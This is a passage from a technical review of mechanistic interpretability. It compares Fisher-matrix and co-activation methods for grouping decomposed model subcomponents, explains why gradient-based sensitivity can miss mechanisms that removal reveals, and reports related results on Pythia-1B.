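Mayner had predicted that Fisher cosine would do poorly when two mechanisms respond to different inputs but affect the output in the same way. In artificial tests with identical output effects and unrelated inputs, co-activation beat Fisher cosine by 0.48 on the adjusted Rand index. Its lead fell to 0.22 when the triggering inputs had a correlation of 0.5. Across all the artificial tests, Fisher cosine was ahead by 0.16, but the confidence interval included zero.

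Fisher cosine did better on 27 further decompositions that Mayner had constructed with known groups, scoring 0.36. K-FAC scored 0.31, and co-activation was at chance. Mayner doesn't count this as a success for Fisher, because the causal importances in these decompositions contained no useful information about the groups. But the result does show that co-activation depends on accurate causal importances, and that gradients can recover some of the structure without them.

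The small trained networks also suit co-activation unusually well. Each function matters only when its own input is nonzero, and SPD trains the causal importances to detect when a function matters. After a successful decomposition, subcomponents of the same function are therefore almost certain to be active together.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a small transformer that had learned to find an earlier copy of a token and repeat whatever came after it. The first layer's subcomponents were active mainly at the earlier copy and the token after it. In the second layer, one subcomponent was active at the final copy and the rest at the token to be repeated. All these subcomponents belong to one mechanism, but several are never active at the same position.

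Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping method misses mechanisms whose subcomponents act at different positions, because it compares causal importances only at the same position. A Fisher matrix could connect these subcomponents, because the gradient of one prediction includes contributions from every position that affects it.

### The same comparison on a language model

Mayner then grouped the subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter language model. Nobody knows the model's true mechanisms, so this test measured how much its predictions changed when only some of the groups remained. The score summarizes the KL divergence over a range of compressed sizes, with lower scores being better. Mayner chose 1,024 groups using separate validation data, on which co-activation, tangent-field and K-FAC had an average score of 0.0080.

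| Similarity measure | Test score above co-activation's |
|---|---|
| Identity-G | 0.0070 |
| K-FAC | 0.0109 |
| Fisher cosine | 0.0113 |
| Tangent-field | 0.0129 |

All four did worse than co-activation, by margins that were large compared with the validation average. Identity-G did better than K-FAC and Fisher cosine, so including output gradients seems to have made the groups less useful for this purpose.

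Co-activation also did better in tests of specific behaviors. In one test, the model should continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Removing the groups selected for this behavior lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 for co-activation, compared with 1.7 for tangent-field and 1.8 for K-FAC. Keeping only the selected groups active restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability for co-activation and almost none for the other two methods.

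However, a drop of 14.2 leaves "her" with a probability below one in a million, about 30 times lower than a uniform choice among the model's 50,277 tokens would give it. The removal therefore did much more than erase the information about which pronoun to use. Mayner also found that removing the co-activation groups disrupted unrelated text more than removing the other methods' groups did.

The design of the language-model test also favors co-activation. The test scores groups by what happens when some of them are removed, and co-activation uses causal importances that VPD trained to predict this. Good results on the test are still useful for compressing or editing the model, but they are weaker evidence about which groups are real mechanisms.

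Mayner's study is therefore strong evidence against using Fisher cosine to group subcomponents that a removal-based method has already found. It doesn't test components derived from the Fisher itself, such as the eigenvectors of an averaged matrix or the directions NPEFF finds. It also doesn't compare the true Fisher with the empirical one.

### Why small changes can miss a mechanism

More generally, a Fisher matrix may miss some mechanisms because it describes the effect of small weight changes, while removing a component is a large change.

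Suppose a two-class model gives "yes" a score of 10a − 2, where a is the strength of a mechanism and currently equals 1. The score is 8, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9997. Without the mechanism, the score would be −2 and the probability 0.12. On a different input, a weaker mechanism with strength b raises the score from 0 to 0.5, and the probability from 0.50 to 0.62.

Removing either mechanism reduces its strength by 1. The table compares the actual KL divergence with the Fisher estimate, ½δᵀFδ. The last column uses the same formula with the empirical Fisher, assuming the observed label is "yes".

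| Mechanism | Actual effect of removal | True Fisher estimate | Empirical Fisher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, confident prediction | 2.12 | 0.017 | 0.000006 |
| Weak, uncertain prediction | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.018 |

The true Fisher is accurate for the weak mechanism but underestimates the strong one by a factor of about 127, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The underestimate occurs because the softmax is *saturated*, with almost all the probability already on "yes". The empirical Fisher underestimates the strong mechanism's effect by a factor of nearly 400,000. If the observed label were "no", it would overestimate that effect by a factor of about 24.

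Bushnaq and colleagues note that this can also happen inside a network. Gradients through a saturated attention softmax, which sets the weight a position gives to each earlier one, tend to underestimate the effect of removing what feeds into it. The earliest removal-based method used gradients to estimate each component's importance. SPD replaced these estimates, partly because they are often poor.

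The problem is worse when a ReLU neuron is off. Suppose the neuron receives +2 from one part of the network and −3 from another. Its total input is −1, so its output is zero, and small changes to either part don't affect it. The second part is important on this input because it keeps the neuron off, and removing it would raise the output to 2, but its gradient is exactly zero.

Scaling each input's matrix, as NPEFF does, helps with a saturated output but can't restore a direction that a closed gate has removed completely. Inputs that leave the gate open might still reveal the mechanism.

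Local methods can be useful despite these problems. Moving the weights along a component from NPEFF, or from the method of Chrisman and colleagues, affected the inputs that use that component much more than other inputs, in some cases even with large steps. But such experiments can't reveal mechanisms that the method missed.

### Comparing sensitivity with removal during training

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compares making small changes to each attention head and feed-forward block of Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, with removing it. These 144 parts are units of the model's architecture rather than components found by a decomposition. The model's task was to close nested brackets correctly, and Ji and colleagues had already identified 26 of the parts as a bracket-matching circuit by removing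 and editing their outputs.

They repeated the measurements at 154 points during training. The *Fisher trace*, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, measured each part's total sensitivity to small weight changes. They compared it with the KL divergence caused by setting the part's output weights to zero. Both measurements use the model's own predictions, so the matrix is the true Fisher.

Changes in a part's Fisher trace tended to accompany changes in the effect of removing it, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. However, most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the model. When Ji and colleagues compared each part's trace with the median removal effect of all 144 parts, instead of the part's own removal effect, the correlation was still 0.50.

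They also measured the *gain Fisher*, which is the sensitivity to scaling a part's whole output up or down slightly. This was much more specific:

| Measure | Correlation with the part's own removal effect | Correlation with the median removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

After adjustment for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relationship with removal (0.07). The gain Fisher works so well because it measures sensitivity in the direction that removal changes the weights. Scaling a part's output is the same as scaling its output weights, and removal scales them to zero. The trace adds up the sensitivity to every possible change in the part's weights, most of which have little to do with removing it.

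This is good evidence that a local matrix can contain the information needed to predict a large change. But one has to know which direction to test, and a decomposition is meant to find those directions. A rank correlation also shows only that the two measures rise and fall together, so the Fisher could still greatly underestimate the size of the effect, as in the saturated example.

The eight attention heads in the first layer share a role, so removing all eight has a much larger effect than the combined effects of removing each one separately. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces followed the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing them all (0.03). Adding up the sensitivities of individual parts, or removing the parts one at a time, can therefore miss a mechanism that several parts perform together.

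It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond artificial bracket strings. At the end of training, a related estimate, based on how freely each part's weights can move, gave a ranking of the 144 parts similar to the one from removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.
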